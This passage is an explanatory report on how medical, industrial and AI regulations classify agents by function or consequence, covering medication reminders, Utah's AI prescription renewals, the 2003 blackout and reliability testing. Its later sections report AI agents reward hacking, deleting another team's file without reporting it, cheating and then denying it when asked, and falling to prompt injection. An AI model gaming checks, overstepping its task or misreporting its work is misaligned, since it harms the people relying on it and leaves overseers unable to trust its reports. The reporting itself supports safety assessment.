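An assistant for patients always fails the third criterion, so the same function can have a different status depending on who reads its output. Software that warns a doctor about a drug interaction is not a device if it meets the other criteria. Similar information for a patient may be a device function, although FDA does not enforce device requirements for it. FDA does actively regulate software that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose as a device, partly because the patient has to act on the result quickly.

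The distinction makes sense as a judgement about risk, since a doctor is more likely to spot bad advice. FDA also considers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. In their March presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that this bias can lead people to follow incorrect advice or to do nothing because the system did not prompt them. The second error is a particular risk with reminders, because someone who used to check the packet every morning may stop after a year of reliable alarms.

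### IEC 62304: assume that the software will fail

IEC 62304, the international standard for how companies develop medical device software, grades software by the harm it could contribute to. Its classes determine how rigorously developers must work, as MathWorks, an engineering software company, explains:

- **Class A:** the software cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk of harm.
- **Class B:** it could contribute to a non-serious injury.
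- **Class C:** it could contribute to death or serious injury.

Software faults are systematic, so developers rarely have a trustworthy failure probability. Under the standard, they assume that the software will fail and then ask what would happen. They can still take into account protections outside the software. If a separate lock on a pill dispenser prevents a second dose, the dispenser's software may be in a lower class.

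Under this assumption, the maker of an assistant that records doses cannot argue for class A by showing that the assistant loses only one entry in 10,000. The assessor assumes that it loses the entry and considers whether the user could then take a second anticoagulant tablet and bleed seriously.

A second edition of IEC 62304 would replace the three classes with two levels. Level I roughly corresponds to class A and level II to classes B and C, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), updated on 22 October, still describes this edition as a draft that companies cannot use in place of the published standard. The final draft stage began on 22 May, and Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) expected publication in late 2026 or later. A delay would not be unusual, since an earlier attempt, IEC's *Health software*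 (2021), was never published.

Merging classes B and C into level II would remove the formal difference between software that could cause a minor injury and software that could kill. Some of that difference may remain in practice, since Johner Institute, a German consultancy, reports that a national committee has discussed letting manufacturers bring back the two classes, to some extent, in their development plans for level II.

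The draft covers health software in general, not just medical devices, and this wider scope may matter more for reminders. Critical Software suggests that it may include wellness apps. A reminder app could then fall under the standard even if no regulator treats it as a device, although a standard alone does not oblige anyone to follow it.

### The patient's condition and the importance of the information

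The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a framework in 2014 that combines two questions. One is how serious the patient's situation is, and the other is how much the software's information contributes to the medical decision. Category IV has the greatest potential impact on patients:

| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
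|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The columns resemble the control categories in the US military standard. Under the framework, classification also depends on who the user is, and a serious situation counts as critical if lay people use the software without professional support.

That provision affects Case B, where the user lives alone. Preventing a dangerous clot is at least a serious matter, so under the provision her situation would count as critical. An assistant that only informs her would be in category II, while one that guides her use of the medicine would be in category III. If the assistant effectively decided when she took each dose, an assessor could argue for category IV.

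FDA has moved away from this approach. The law firm Cooley (2023) noted that the agency's 2022 guidance on decision support was no longer based on the framework. FDA still refers readers to the framework for additional information. On 7 January 2026 the agency also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to *"Deregulation" on the Menu* by the law firm Sheppard Mullin (2026). The decision support guidance that FDA reissued three weeks later still lists the withdrawn document among the agency's existing policies.

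### Rule 11 in the EU

Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation also classifies software by possible harm. As adopted in 2017, it puts software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa. The software moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, or to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Rule 11 has separate provisions for software that monitors the body, and all other medical device software is in class I.

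Under a literal reading of Rule 11, an assistant that advises on anticoagulant doses is in class III, because a wrong dose could kill the patient. EU guidance that maps the IMDRF categories onto the rule is less strict, and would probably put the assistant in class IIb if it only guides the patient's decisions. A fixed alarm may not be a medical device at all, since it only stores a time and goes off at that time.

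The difference between class I and class IIa also matters under the EU AI Act. Software in class IIa or above generally needs an assessment by a notified body, so if it uses AI, it meets the Act's third-party assessment condition for high-risk systems.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the Medical Device Regulation, including a revision of Rule 11 that would allow some software into lower classes. The proposal has no legal effect unless the Parliament and the Council adopt it.

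Under Rule 11 and the IMDRF framework, an assessor first checks whether the maker intends the software for a medical purpose, and only then grades the harm it could cause. The current edition of IEC 62304 also applies to medical device software. If the provider of a general-purpose agent does not intend it for medical use, an assessor may never consider the risk of a fatal overdose under these schemes.

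### How much harm a wrong dose can do

Anticoagulants are among the medicines most likely to put older people in hospital. *Emergency Hospitalizations for Adverse Drug Events in Older Americans* (Budnitz et al., 2011) estimated that harmful reactions to medicines caused about 100,000 emergency hospital admissions a year among people aged 65 or over. Warfarin, an anticoagulant, was involved in about a third of them, and insulin in about one in seven.

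Unintentional overdoses accounted for roughly two-thirds of the admissions. That category included patients whose bodies cleared a medicine too slowly, so the share who took an extra dose was smaller. The data came from 2007 to 2009, before newer anticoagulants replaced much warfarin use. The study is good evidence that dosing errors with these medicines can be dangerous, but it cannot show how many of those errors a reminder would cause or prevent.

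Harm from missed doses is harder to count, because a doctor who treats a stroke may never learn that the patient had stopped taking an anticoagulant. US labels for the newer anticoagulants warn that stopping them early increases the risk of clots.

The right response to a missed dose can also depend on the stage of treatment. The US instructions for rivaroxaban, one of these newer medicines, tell a patient who takes 15 mg twice a day to make up a missed dose on the same day, even if that means taking two tablets at once. They tell a patient who takes it once a day not to double the dose. Someone being treated for a clot usually changes from the first schedule to the second after three weeks. An assistant with an outdated prescription could therefore tell a patient to double a dose after the change, when doing so is dangerous.

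Conventional apps have made dosing errors too. In *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose*, Huckvale and colleagues (2015) tested 46 apps and found that 67% risked recommending an inappropriate dose. Most did not check whether users had entered plausible numbers. The apps are now old, but the study shows that even simple arithmetic software can be unsafe when nobody examines it before release.

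Language models with good medical knowledge may also give bad advice in a conversation. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people medical scenarios. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people who used the same models did so in less than 35%. Some users gave the models incomplete information. The models were older than those on sale in December 2026, and the scenarios concerned symptoms rather than dosing. But someone who forgets to mention a recent change of dose could mislead a better model in the same way.

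Reliable scheduling is a separate skill. Even the best model in *SMH-Bench* failed more than a quarter of the household scheduling tasks. Those tasks involved appliances, so they are only indirect evidence about medicine schedules. But an assistant that failed as often with medicines would be far too unreliable to use without another check.

### Utah's automated prescription renewals

Since January 2026, Utah has let an AI service called Doctronic renew prescriptions for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the number of medicines at 192. The list excludes pain medicines, ADHD medicines and injectables, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

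Nonalgorithmic's blog article *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a system that asks patients questions and decides whether to renew a medicine that a licensed professional has already prescribed. Doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the renewals go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after they do. From then on, the system works alone unless its rules require it to involve a clinician.

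In the first five months of Doctronic's Utah pilot, the AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of those recommendations. A disagreement does not mean that a patient was harmed, and some disagreements may have concerned missing information. The doctors worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small.

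Nonalgorithmic gives later figures from data that journalists obtained from the state. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. The company has reported 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Even if it had followed up 600 completed renewals and found no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as one in 200, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rare but fatal mistake would take many more renewals.

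Utah could start the pilot because its officials can waive state laws for companies testing new technology. In March, 11 members of the state's medical licensing board asked Utah to stop the pilot, citing side effects and drug interactions (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene (AP, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). By October, Utah had pilots with three more companies (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

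### Case B, one ability at a time

Suppose the user in Case B starts with a fixed alarm and her assistant gradually gains abilities. Unless otherwise stated in the table, assume that the maker advertises each ability and that nothing outside the software would catch a mistake.

| Version | By intended function, under FDA policy | By consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed alarm | No active regulation | Not safety-critical if she has a reliable second check, such as a dated pill box |
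| Dose log that answers questions | Probably no active regulation | Safety-critical |
| Agent that reads prescriptions and reschedules doses | Regulated device | Safety-critical |
| Agent that also orders refills | Ordering alone is probably not a device function, but rescheduling remains regulated | Safety-critical |

A fixed alarm reminds a user to take her tablet at eight every morning. If it fails, the tablet stays in that day's compartment of her pill box, where she or a visitor can see it. One late dose is unlikely to cause serious harm, and the box makes a long series of missed doses less likely. An assessor could therefore argue for class A under IEC 62304. If the user had no box and could not keep track of her doses, the same alarm could be in class C.

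**The dose log** is the version of the assistant first described in Case B. FDA does not actively regulate recording and reminders, but a lost entry could still lead to a double dose. The user may not question the assistant's answer because it sounds like a plain fact from her records. This is the first version for which the two rules clearly give different classifications.

An agent that reads prescriptions can make a mistake before it sends the first reminder. Methotrexate, for example, is taken weekly for rheumatoid arthritis, and taking it every day can be fatal. If the agent misreads "weekly" as "daily", it will remind the patient to take the drug every day, even if its scheduling works correctly.

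Rescheduling a missed dose adds a treatment decision. An agent that repeats a reminder in 20 minutes because the user asked is only following her settings. But if she wakes up at noon and the agent tells her whether to take the morning dose, it has made a recommendation for a particular patient, which the FDA regulates. If the maker intends the agent to do this, classification by function and classification by consequence both call for scrutiny. If the maker of a general-purpose assistant never mentions medicines, classification by function may still give it no medical class.

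**The agent that orders refills** could fail to place an order and leave her without tablets for several days, or order the wrong strength. A pharmacist can catch some of these mistakes. Ordering a refill that her doctor has already authorised is much closer to shopping than to medicine. Renewing an expired prescription is different because it normally requires a licensed prescriber, which is why Utah had to waive its laws.

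Automatic ordering can also remove a useful warning. Someone who takes two tablets a day instead of one runs out in half the time, and the empty packet is a sign that something is wrong. If the agent orders more before then, she may never notice. The pharmacy might question an early order, but the agent could send it to a different pharmacy that does not have her full record.

### Whether "low risk" covers the later versions

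In a list of examples, FDA says it leaves these functions alone because "they pose lower risk to the public". Its software policy also describes reminders as a way to help people take their medicines as prescribed. Requiring a full device review for every alarm could keep useful apps off the market, including for people who would forget more doses without them.

This reasoning works well for a fixed alarm. A clinician has already chosen the schedule, the user can check it against the packet, and if the alarm fails to sound, she is mostly no worse off than she would be without one. The reasoning works less well for a medication log that answers questions, because a wrong answer can cause an overdose that an alarm would not. It does not cover an agent that changes the schedule, and FDA's own policy makes the same distinction.

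Refills are harder to judge than reminders. They may be more beneficial, since nobody can take a medicine that has run out. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* lists better continuity and wider access among the expected benefits. A larger benefit is a reason to accept some risk after someone has measured it, but it does not make the risk low. The pilot is supposed to measure that risk.

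FDA's policy also classifies reminders by function, regardless of the medicine. A reminder to take a vitamin has the same status as a reminder to take warfarin, although a mistake with warfarin is far more dangerous. The provider of a general-purpose assistant cannot know in advance which medicines its customers will take, but its software can check each medicine's name when a customer enters it. If the medicine is on a short list of the most dangerous ones, the software could refuse to answer dosing questions about it or to change its schedule.

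## Industrial dashboards

The agent in Case C summarises alarms at a chemical plant, and the control-room staff decide what to do. Like the medication reminder, it can at first cause harm only through what people do in response. But a misleading summary could hurt far more people than a bad reminder, including those who live near the plant.

### The layers of a plant

Operational technology (OT) means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Engineers often describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, which arranges them in levels from the machinery up to the offices. The levels below follow *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partners, including Australia's cyber agency.

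| Level | Contents | Example in Case C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | A pressure sensor on the reactor |
| 1 | Controllers that regulate the process automatically | The controller that holds the pressure at its set point |
| 2 | Operator screens and local supervision | The control room's alarm display |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The archive of past sensor readings |
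| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Maintenance orders and email |

A hazardous plant normally also has a separate safety system, such as the reactor shutdown system discussed earlier. It has its own sensors and valves and stops the process when a reading passes a fixed limit, whatever the operators are doing. But some hazards, such as a slow leak from a storage tank, may never push a reading past its limit, and someone has to know about the leak before they can isolate the tank or clear the area.

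CISA reports that companies typically use predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. An agent that summarises an exported copy of the alarms fits this pattern. If the owner then lets the same agent change set points, it can affect the controllers at level 1.

A display that controls nothing can still cause harm. Operators may act on false information, for example by draining a tank that the summary wrongly describes as overfull. They may also fail to act because the display omits something. Omissions are harder to notice, because a screen showing no alarms looks the same whether the plant is running well or the alarms have stopped working.

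### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, an alarm program failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. It failed silently, so the operators did not know they had stopped receiving alarms. BTW Media puts the failure at about 14:14 and the loss of the first major power line, after it touched a tree, at 15:05:41.

Trees caused two more of the company's major lines to fail within the next hour. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and from 15:39 the smaller lines around them began to fail. Another major line shut down at 16:05:57, and the failures spread far beyond Ohio. By 16:12, parts of the north-eastern US and Canada had split into separate electrical islands.

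The blackout affected about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The affected area had been using 61,800 megawatts. Some parts of the US had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost in the US ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

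The operators had time to prevent the blackout. The Task Force calculated that just before the first major line failed, the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible faults, including the loss of that line. After that loss, industry rules gave operators 30 minutes to prepare the grid for the next fault, and an hour passed before the line failure that set off the wider collapse. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system in the Cleveland area.

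### How much the alarm failure explains

FirstEnergy soon blamed the alarms. As Shepard (2003), in *Line Failure Alarm System May be Cause of Blackout*, reported three days later, the company said it had missed the line failures because its alarm system was not working. The official investigation found a much longer list of causes:

- FirstEnergy had not done the studies it needed to understand how vulnerable the Cleveland–Akron area was to voltage problems.
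- It had let trees grow too close to its lines.
- Its staff did not use their analysis software to check the state of the grid, and they did not warn neighbouring companies of the emergency.
- MISO, the organisation that coordinated the regional grid, was using out-of-date data and did not detect the problem in time to help.
- The industry's rules had no detailed requirements for monitoring and testing critical control-room software.

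NERC, which set those rules, went further in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). It rejected explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and attributed the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations.

The alarm failure alone was not enough to cause the blackout. With better tree trimming, the three lines might have stayed in service, and the silent alarms would have mattered much less. It is also uncertain whether operators with working alarms would have cut power to customers in Cleveland quickly enough to prevent the blackout.

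But an assessor who classifies by consequence only needs to show that a failure could realistically contribute to an accident, not that it would cause one by itself. In 2003, the alarm failure removed the operators' best chance to act during the hour when action would have worked. The operators also had MISO as a second source of information. According to Shepard, a MISO spokeswoman described at least three conversations with FirstEnergy as the problems grew. But this backup failed on the same afternoon as the alarms, for unrelated reasons.

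This matters for Case C's initial low class, which depends on the staff having another source of information. An assessor should check that this source works and that the staff use it, because documents showing that it exists are weak evidence of either.

### What CISA and its partners advise

The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary and does not assign safety classes. The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They explain that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that it can invent plausible data that would mislead the people making those decisions.

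The guidance also covers agents that only summarise alarms, even though they make no decisions. CISA warns that people who rely too much on AI may overlook safety information that the AI has missed, and may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. It recommends training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

False alarms are a risk too, because they distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. The agencies advise owners to compare the number of false positives with the number of real events. Suppose a plant has 2,000 alarms a day and two of them need urgent action. An agent that flags 99% of the urgent alarms and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce about 22 flags a day, but only about two would be urgent. Staff might reasonably start to ignore its flags. The developer could make the agent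 flag fewer alarms, but it would then miss more of the urgent ones.

CISA prefers "push-based" designs for connecting a plant to an AI system, in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no permanent way back in. With this design, an attacker who hid instructions in a maintenance note in the first stage of Case C could corrupt the summary, but the agent would have no route to a valve. Write access removes this protection because the agent's commands must enter the plant.

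The agencies also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. Owners should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be before they switch. They should log the agent's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish its actions from those of staff and other machines. They should also ask suppliers to disclose any sign that an AI system can give improper advice.

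One example in the guidance shows how easily people overlook errors of omission. A fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days in advance. The only risk the example lists is that the company might replace equipment too early. The company requires reliable detection, but the example omits the more dangerous error, in which the AI gives no warning and the generator fails.

### The AI Act's entry on critical infrastructure

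Annex III of the AI Act lists safety components in critical infrastructure as a high-risk use. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, sets out three conditions that a system must meet:

- Its provider intends it to be a safety component.
- It helps to run critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or to supply water, gas, heating or electricity.
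- A member state has designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive on the resilience of essential services.

To meet the first condition, the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. It can do this by detecting dangerous situations, by finding urgent maintenance needs, by preventing, limiting or mitigating harm, or by supervising another system that does one of these things. Systems that only inform people, organise work or improve efficiency do not count, and neither do systems used solely for cybersecurity.

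The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page on its help site for the Act, has examples on both sides of the line:

| AI system | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It has a direct safety function |
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | It meets the definition of a safety component |
| Detector of heavy objects on weak bridges | Yes | A missed object could lead to a collapse |
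| Traffic monitor that adjusts traffic lights | Yes | It limits physical harm on the road |
| Live translation between a transport control centre and drivers | Yes | Staff need to understand each other for safe operation |
| Anomaly detector that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Anomaly detector whose findings a grid operator checks | No | It only adds to the information available for decisions |
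| Outage warning for a grid control centre | No | It is one precaution among several |
| Forecast of grid imbalances | No | The link to possible harm is not direct |
| Maintenance predictor for gas pipelines | No | Separate safety systems keep working |

The two anomaly detectors are hard to tell apart because both examine data from an electricity grid and report to people who decide what to do. The difference seems to be that the first supports named critical functions, but an operator who checks an anomaly may well be deciding whether to shut something down. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that under the draft, human involvement does not change whether a system with a listed purpose is high-risk, so the operator's check cannot be the whole reason for the difference.

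The Commission also treats the fact that a system is dispensable as evidence both for and against calling it a safety component. It describes the bridge detector as an additional safety component, like an emergency button, that isn't needed to manage the bridge. But it excludes a maintenance predictor for road infrastructure partly because the infrastructure can function without it. An emergency button is also unnecessary on an ordinary day, so this test is a poor guide to what happens in an emergency.

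### The designation condition

The third condition is about the organisation, not the AI system. Two neighbouring water companies could use the same AI pressure sensor, and it would be high-risk only at the one its government had designated. Governments designate organisations whose services society depends on, so designation reflects consequences in a broad sense, but not what a failure of the sensor could do to people living beside the pipes.

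A provider may not know which of its customers meet the condition. McCann FitzGerald reports that operators do not have to disclose their designation to suppliers and can instead require high-risk compliance in their purchasing documents. A cautious provider would probably build to the high-risk standard for all customers.

The condition might not survive a legal challenge. Modulos' *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI governance software, argues that the condition is not obviously in the Act's definition of critical infrastructure. A provider that relied on the draft could satisfy the Commission and still lose before a national authority or a court. In May 2026, Modulos wrote that many infrastructure operators had not yet been designated.

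The Act's exemption for older systems is temporary for public authorities, which must bring theirs into compliance by 2 August 2030, according to McCann FitzGerald. A city that runs its own waterworks could therefore face duties that a private company using the same software would not.

### Would the 2003 alarm program have been high-risk?

If FirstEnergy's alarm program had used AI and the company had been a designated critical entity in the EU, the closest example would be the outage warning, which the Commission excludes. It reasons that a false warning does not create an outage, since the system only gives the control centre more options.

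That reasoning considers the wrong kind of error for this case. In 2003 the alarm program gave no warning, and the operators carried on as if the grid were healthy. The Commission does consider missed detections in its bridge example, where an unnoticed lorry could bring down a bridge with people on it. Considering them for a grid as well would be more consistent.

Describing a system as "one measure among others" is a good reason for a lower class only after someone has checked the other measures. Grid operators have several other safeguards, and the blackout had many causes besides the alarms, but FirstEnergy's other safeguards failed too. Some exclusion is still reasonable, because a high-risk class that covered every tool that might help to prevent an outage would include weather forecasts and the control room's telephones.

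Article 3(14) defines "safety component" to include components whose failure endangers people or property. Annex III uses the same term, so this part of the definition should help classify industrial dashboards. The Commission appears to apply it to a traffic control system whose main advantage is smoother traffic. One of its reasons for including that system is that a malfunction could cause accidents or delay ambulances.

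The European Commission reasons differently about the imbalance forecast. It accepts that a wrong forecast could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but still excludes the system because the link to harm is not direct. The draft therefore seems to apply the failure limb to critical infrastructure only when harm follows more or less immediately. This excludes most information systems, because an operator almost always makes a decision between seeing the information and any resulting accident.

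The narrow reading is reasonable for software that forecasts next week's demand. It is much less convincing for an alarm display, because operators may have no other prompt to act. The scope could still change. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission, in its May 2026 annual review, noted proposals to add systems integral to the reliability and continuity of infrastructure but considered it too early to amend the list.

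### Case C at each step

Suppose the plant's owner gives the agent more authority in stages. At every stage, the provider describes it as a tool for summarising alarms, while the owner wants better set points to raise output. The last column gives the software criticality index from the US military standard, where 1 is the most demanding.

| Stage | Function rule | Consequence rule | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
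| Read-only summary, with a separate alarm display that staff use | Not safety-critical | Not safety-critical | 3 |
| Read-only summary that staff rely on | Not safety-critical | Safety-critical | 1 |
| Recommended set points that staff check and enter | Not safety-critical | Safety-critical | 2 |
| Write access to set points | Not safety-critical | Safety-critical | 1 |

**Read-only summary.** While staff use the separate display, a bad summary is mostly a nuisance. A stricter assessor could still call the agent safety-critical, because an omission might contribute to a chemical release. The 2003 blackout supports that caution. The lower class is reasonable only if the plant regularly checks that the display works and that staff look at it. They may gradually stop looking, especially if the summaries are good, and the agent would then move from the first row to the second.

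The function rule gives the same answer in both rows, as long as the provider sells the agent as a way to save reading time. If the provider advertised that the agent catches dangerous alarms that staff overlook, the agent would have a safety function and would be safety-critical at every stage.

**Recommended set points.** The agent might suggest a higher reactor temperature to speed up production. If the suggestion is wrong, the reaction could produce heat faster than the cooling system can remove it. The index is 2 because an operator has to enter the new value and can first compare it with the plant's written limits. Without an independent way to check the suggestion, the operator would just be copying it, and the index would be 1.

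The index is less demanding at this stage than for a read-only summary that staff rely on, even though the agent seems to have more authority. An operator who receives a recommendation at least knows there is a decision to make.

With write access, the agent now changes the set points itself, and the automatic controllers follow them. The separate safety system may still shut down the reactor in time, but under the military standard that only moves the agent from control category 1 to category 2. Both categories have an index of 1 when an accident could kill people. The function rule gives the same result as before because the agent's stated purpose has not changed.

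The AI Act probably does not make the agent high-risk at any stage. The Act's entry on critical infrastructure does not include chemical production, although it might cover a plant's supply of heating to nearby homes. The reactor may fall under EU law on pressure equipment, but an agent that sends targets to existing controllers is probably not a component of the reactor, just as the home assistant is probably not a component of the boiler. If so, Article 25 would give the owner no new duties when it grants the agent write access. Other law may fill some of this gap. The EU's Seveso III Directive requires operators of sites with large quantities of dangerous substances to review their safety documents before modifications that could significantly affect the risk of a major accident.

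If a designated gas network operator used the same agent, the agent's classification under the Act would depend more on the stage. The read-only summary would probably stay outside the high-risk class, like the outage warning, although the operator would have to explain how it differs from the anomaly detector that is included. Recommended pressure settings are harder to classify. With write access, the agent would resemble the system that adjusts traffic lights, and a mistake could endanger people directly. The provider could reply that the agent only improves efficiency, and the draft excludes such systems when they have no direct protective function. A regulator would then have to rely on the failure limb to classify the agent as high-risk.

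The operator probably could not avoid this result by splitting the agent in two. As Modulos explains, the draft treats linked systems as one if together they serve a high-risk purpose. If one agent interpreted the alarms and another changed the pressure settings in response, a regulator could assess them as a single system.

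## What can lower the class: reliability, independent safeguards and human approval

An agent that can turn on an oven or change a reactor's set points starts in a high class under the consequence rule. Its maker may argue for a lower class because the agent almost never makes a dangerous mistake, because a separate safeguard would keep a mistake from hurting anyone, or because a person approves each action. Safety engineers, who have long dealt with these arguments in ordinary control systems, give far more credit to a separate safety device than to a record of reliability or human oversight.

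### The limit on claims of reliability

Most control equipment in a plant is not built as a safety system. It holds temperatures and pressures at their targets, mainly for economic reasons, but its failure can still create a danger that the safety system has to deal with. IEC 61508 allows engineers to treat such a controller as ordinary equipment under certain conditions. IEC's summary of them appears in Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To*, a help page from a maker of industrial controls:

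- The engineers assume that the controller fails dangerously more often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in 11 years.
- They demonstrate that it achieves the rate they have assumed.
- They identify all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failures.
- They keep it separate from, and independent of, every safety system.

A rate of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour is the upper end of the SIL 1 range for functions that act continuously. Claiming a lower rate for an ordinary controller would mean claiming a SIL without building and documenting it as a safety system. An owner who believes that a controller fails dangerously once in 50 years can either do that work or assume at least one dangerous failure every 11 years.

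In Case C, the plant's owner could try to treat the agent as an ordinary controller after giving it write access. The owner could meet the first condition by assuming that the agent writes one dangerous set point a year, since that is about 10⁻⁴ per hour. The condition on foreseeable failures is much harder to meet, because an agent's failures are harder to list than those of a valve, which can stick open, stick closed or leak. An agent can misread a request, rely on an old maintenance note or obey a hidden instruction, and nobody can be sure that the list is complete. Brazendale (1995) raised the same problem about computer-based systems in general, whose failure modes are "complex, very large in number, and not always predictable".

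The owner also has to check that the safety system can handle how often the ordinary controller fails. Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems*, a post on an engineering forum, advises that these failures should not trigger the safety system more often than its designers expected.

### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose the maker of the home assistant in Case A wants to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 oven tasks end in a dangerous command. If the true chance of failure is p, the chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers find the value of p for which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

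(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean trials, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 clean trials. If the agent fails once, they need about 47,000 trials in total.

A company can run this many trials in a simulator. If each takes five minutes, 100 simulated homes could finish 30,000 in about a day. Making the trials independent and similar to real use is harder. Running one prompt 30,000 times reveals little about other prompts, and Brazendale warned that users will eventually give a system some input that its designers never tested. The result might be trivial, or the system might open a valve at the wrong time. The testers also have to start again when the provider replaces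 the model.

Even a proven rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a popular product. If a million households each gave the assistant one oven task a day, it could send up to 100 dangerous commands every day.

### Current rates of misbehaviour

The best current agents misbehave far more often than that in tests, although the tests measure something different. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched on 1 December 2026, includes a benchmark for "reward hacking". This means that an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system instead of doing the job properly. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives results for some of the 20 models:

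| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The lowest rate is 80 times higher than 1 in 10,000. In one scenario, someone asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Similarly, an agent trying to meet an energy target in a home or a plant could turn off a heater that someone else needs.

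But these percentages don't measure how often an agent gives a dangerous command. Most cheating of this kind would injure nobody, and the benchmark does not count honest mistakes, such as setting an oven to the wrong temperature. A different set of scenarios would give different rates.

The benchmark is also too small to support a claimed rate of 1 in 10,000. According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, which suggests about 125 runs per model. A model that never cheated in 125 independent runs could still cheat up to 2.4% of the time, and repeats of the same scenario are not fully independent. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The results can help a maker choose between models, but they cannot show that any of them is reliable enough to control an oven without a safeguard.

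A low rate of one kind of failure is weak evidence of a low rate of others. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but two of Google's did best in Gray Swan's separate test of prompt injection. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives attackers' success rates over 15 attacks as 2.3% against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A maker who argued for a lower class on grounds of reliability would need good results on both tests and a low rate of ordinary mistakes.

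Makers cannot rely on agents to report their own failures. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. AISI counts cheating with a separate AI monitor that reads the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions. It treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

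Incidents outside such tests are even harder to turn into a rate, because nobody knows how many runs passed without one. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone.

### Layers of protection analysis

An owner can make a plant safe without proving that the agent is reliable, by assuming that it will fail and calculating what the other protections would do. Chemical engineers often use layers of protection analysis (LOPA) for this. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes the method, which analysts apply to one hazardous event at a time:

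1. List the possible causes and estimate how many times a year each one occurs.
2. For each protection, write down the probability that it fails when needed. A protection that would not help against that cause gets a 1.
3. Multiply the frequency of each cause by these probabilities.
4. Add the results for all the causes and compare the total with the highest tolerable frequency.

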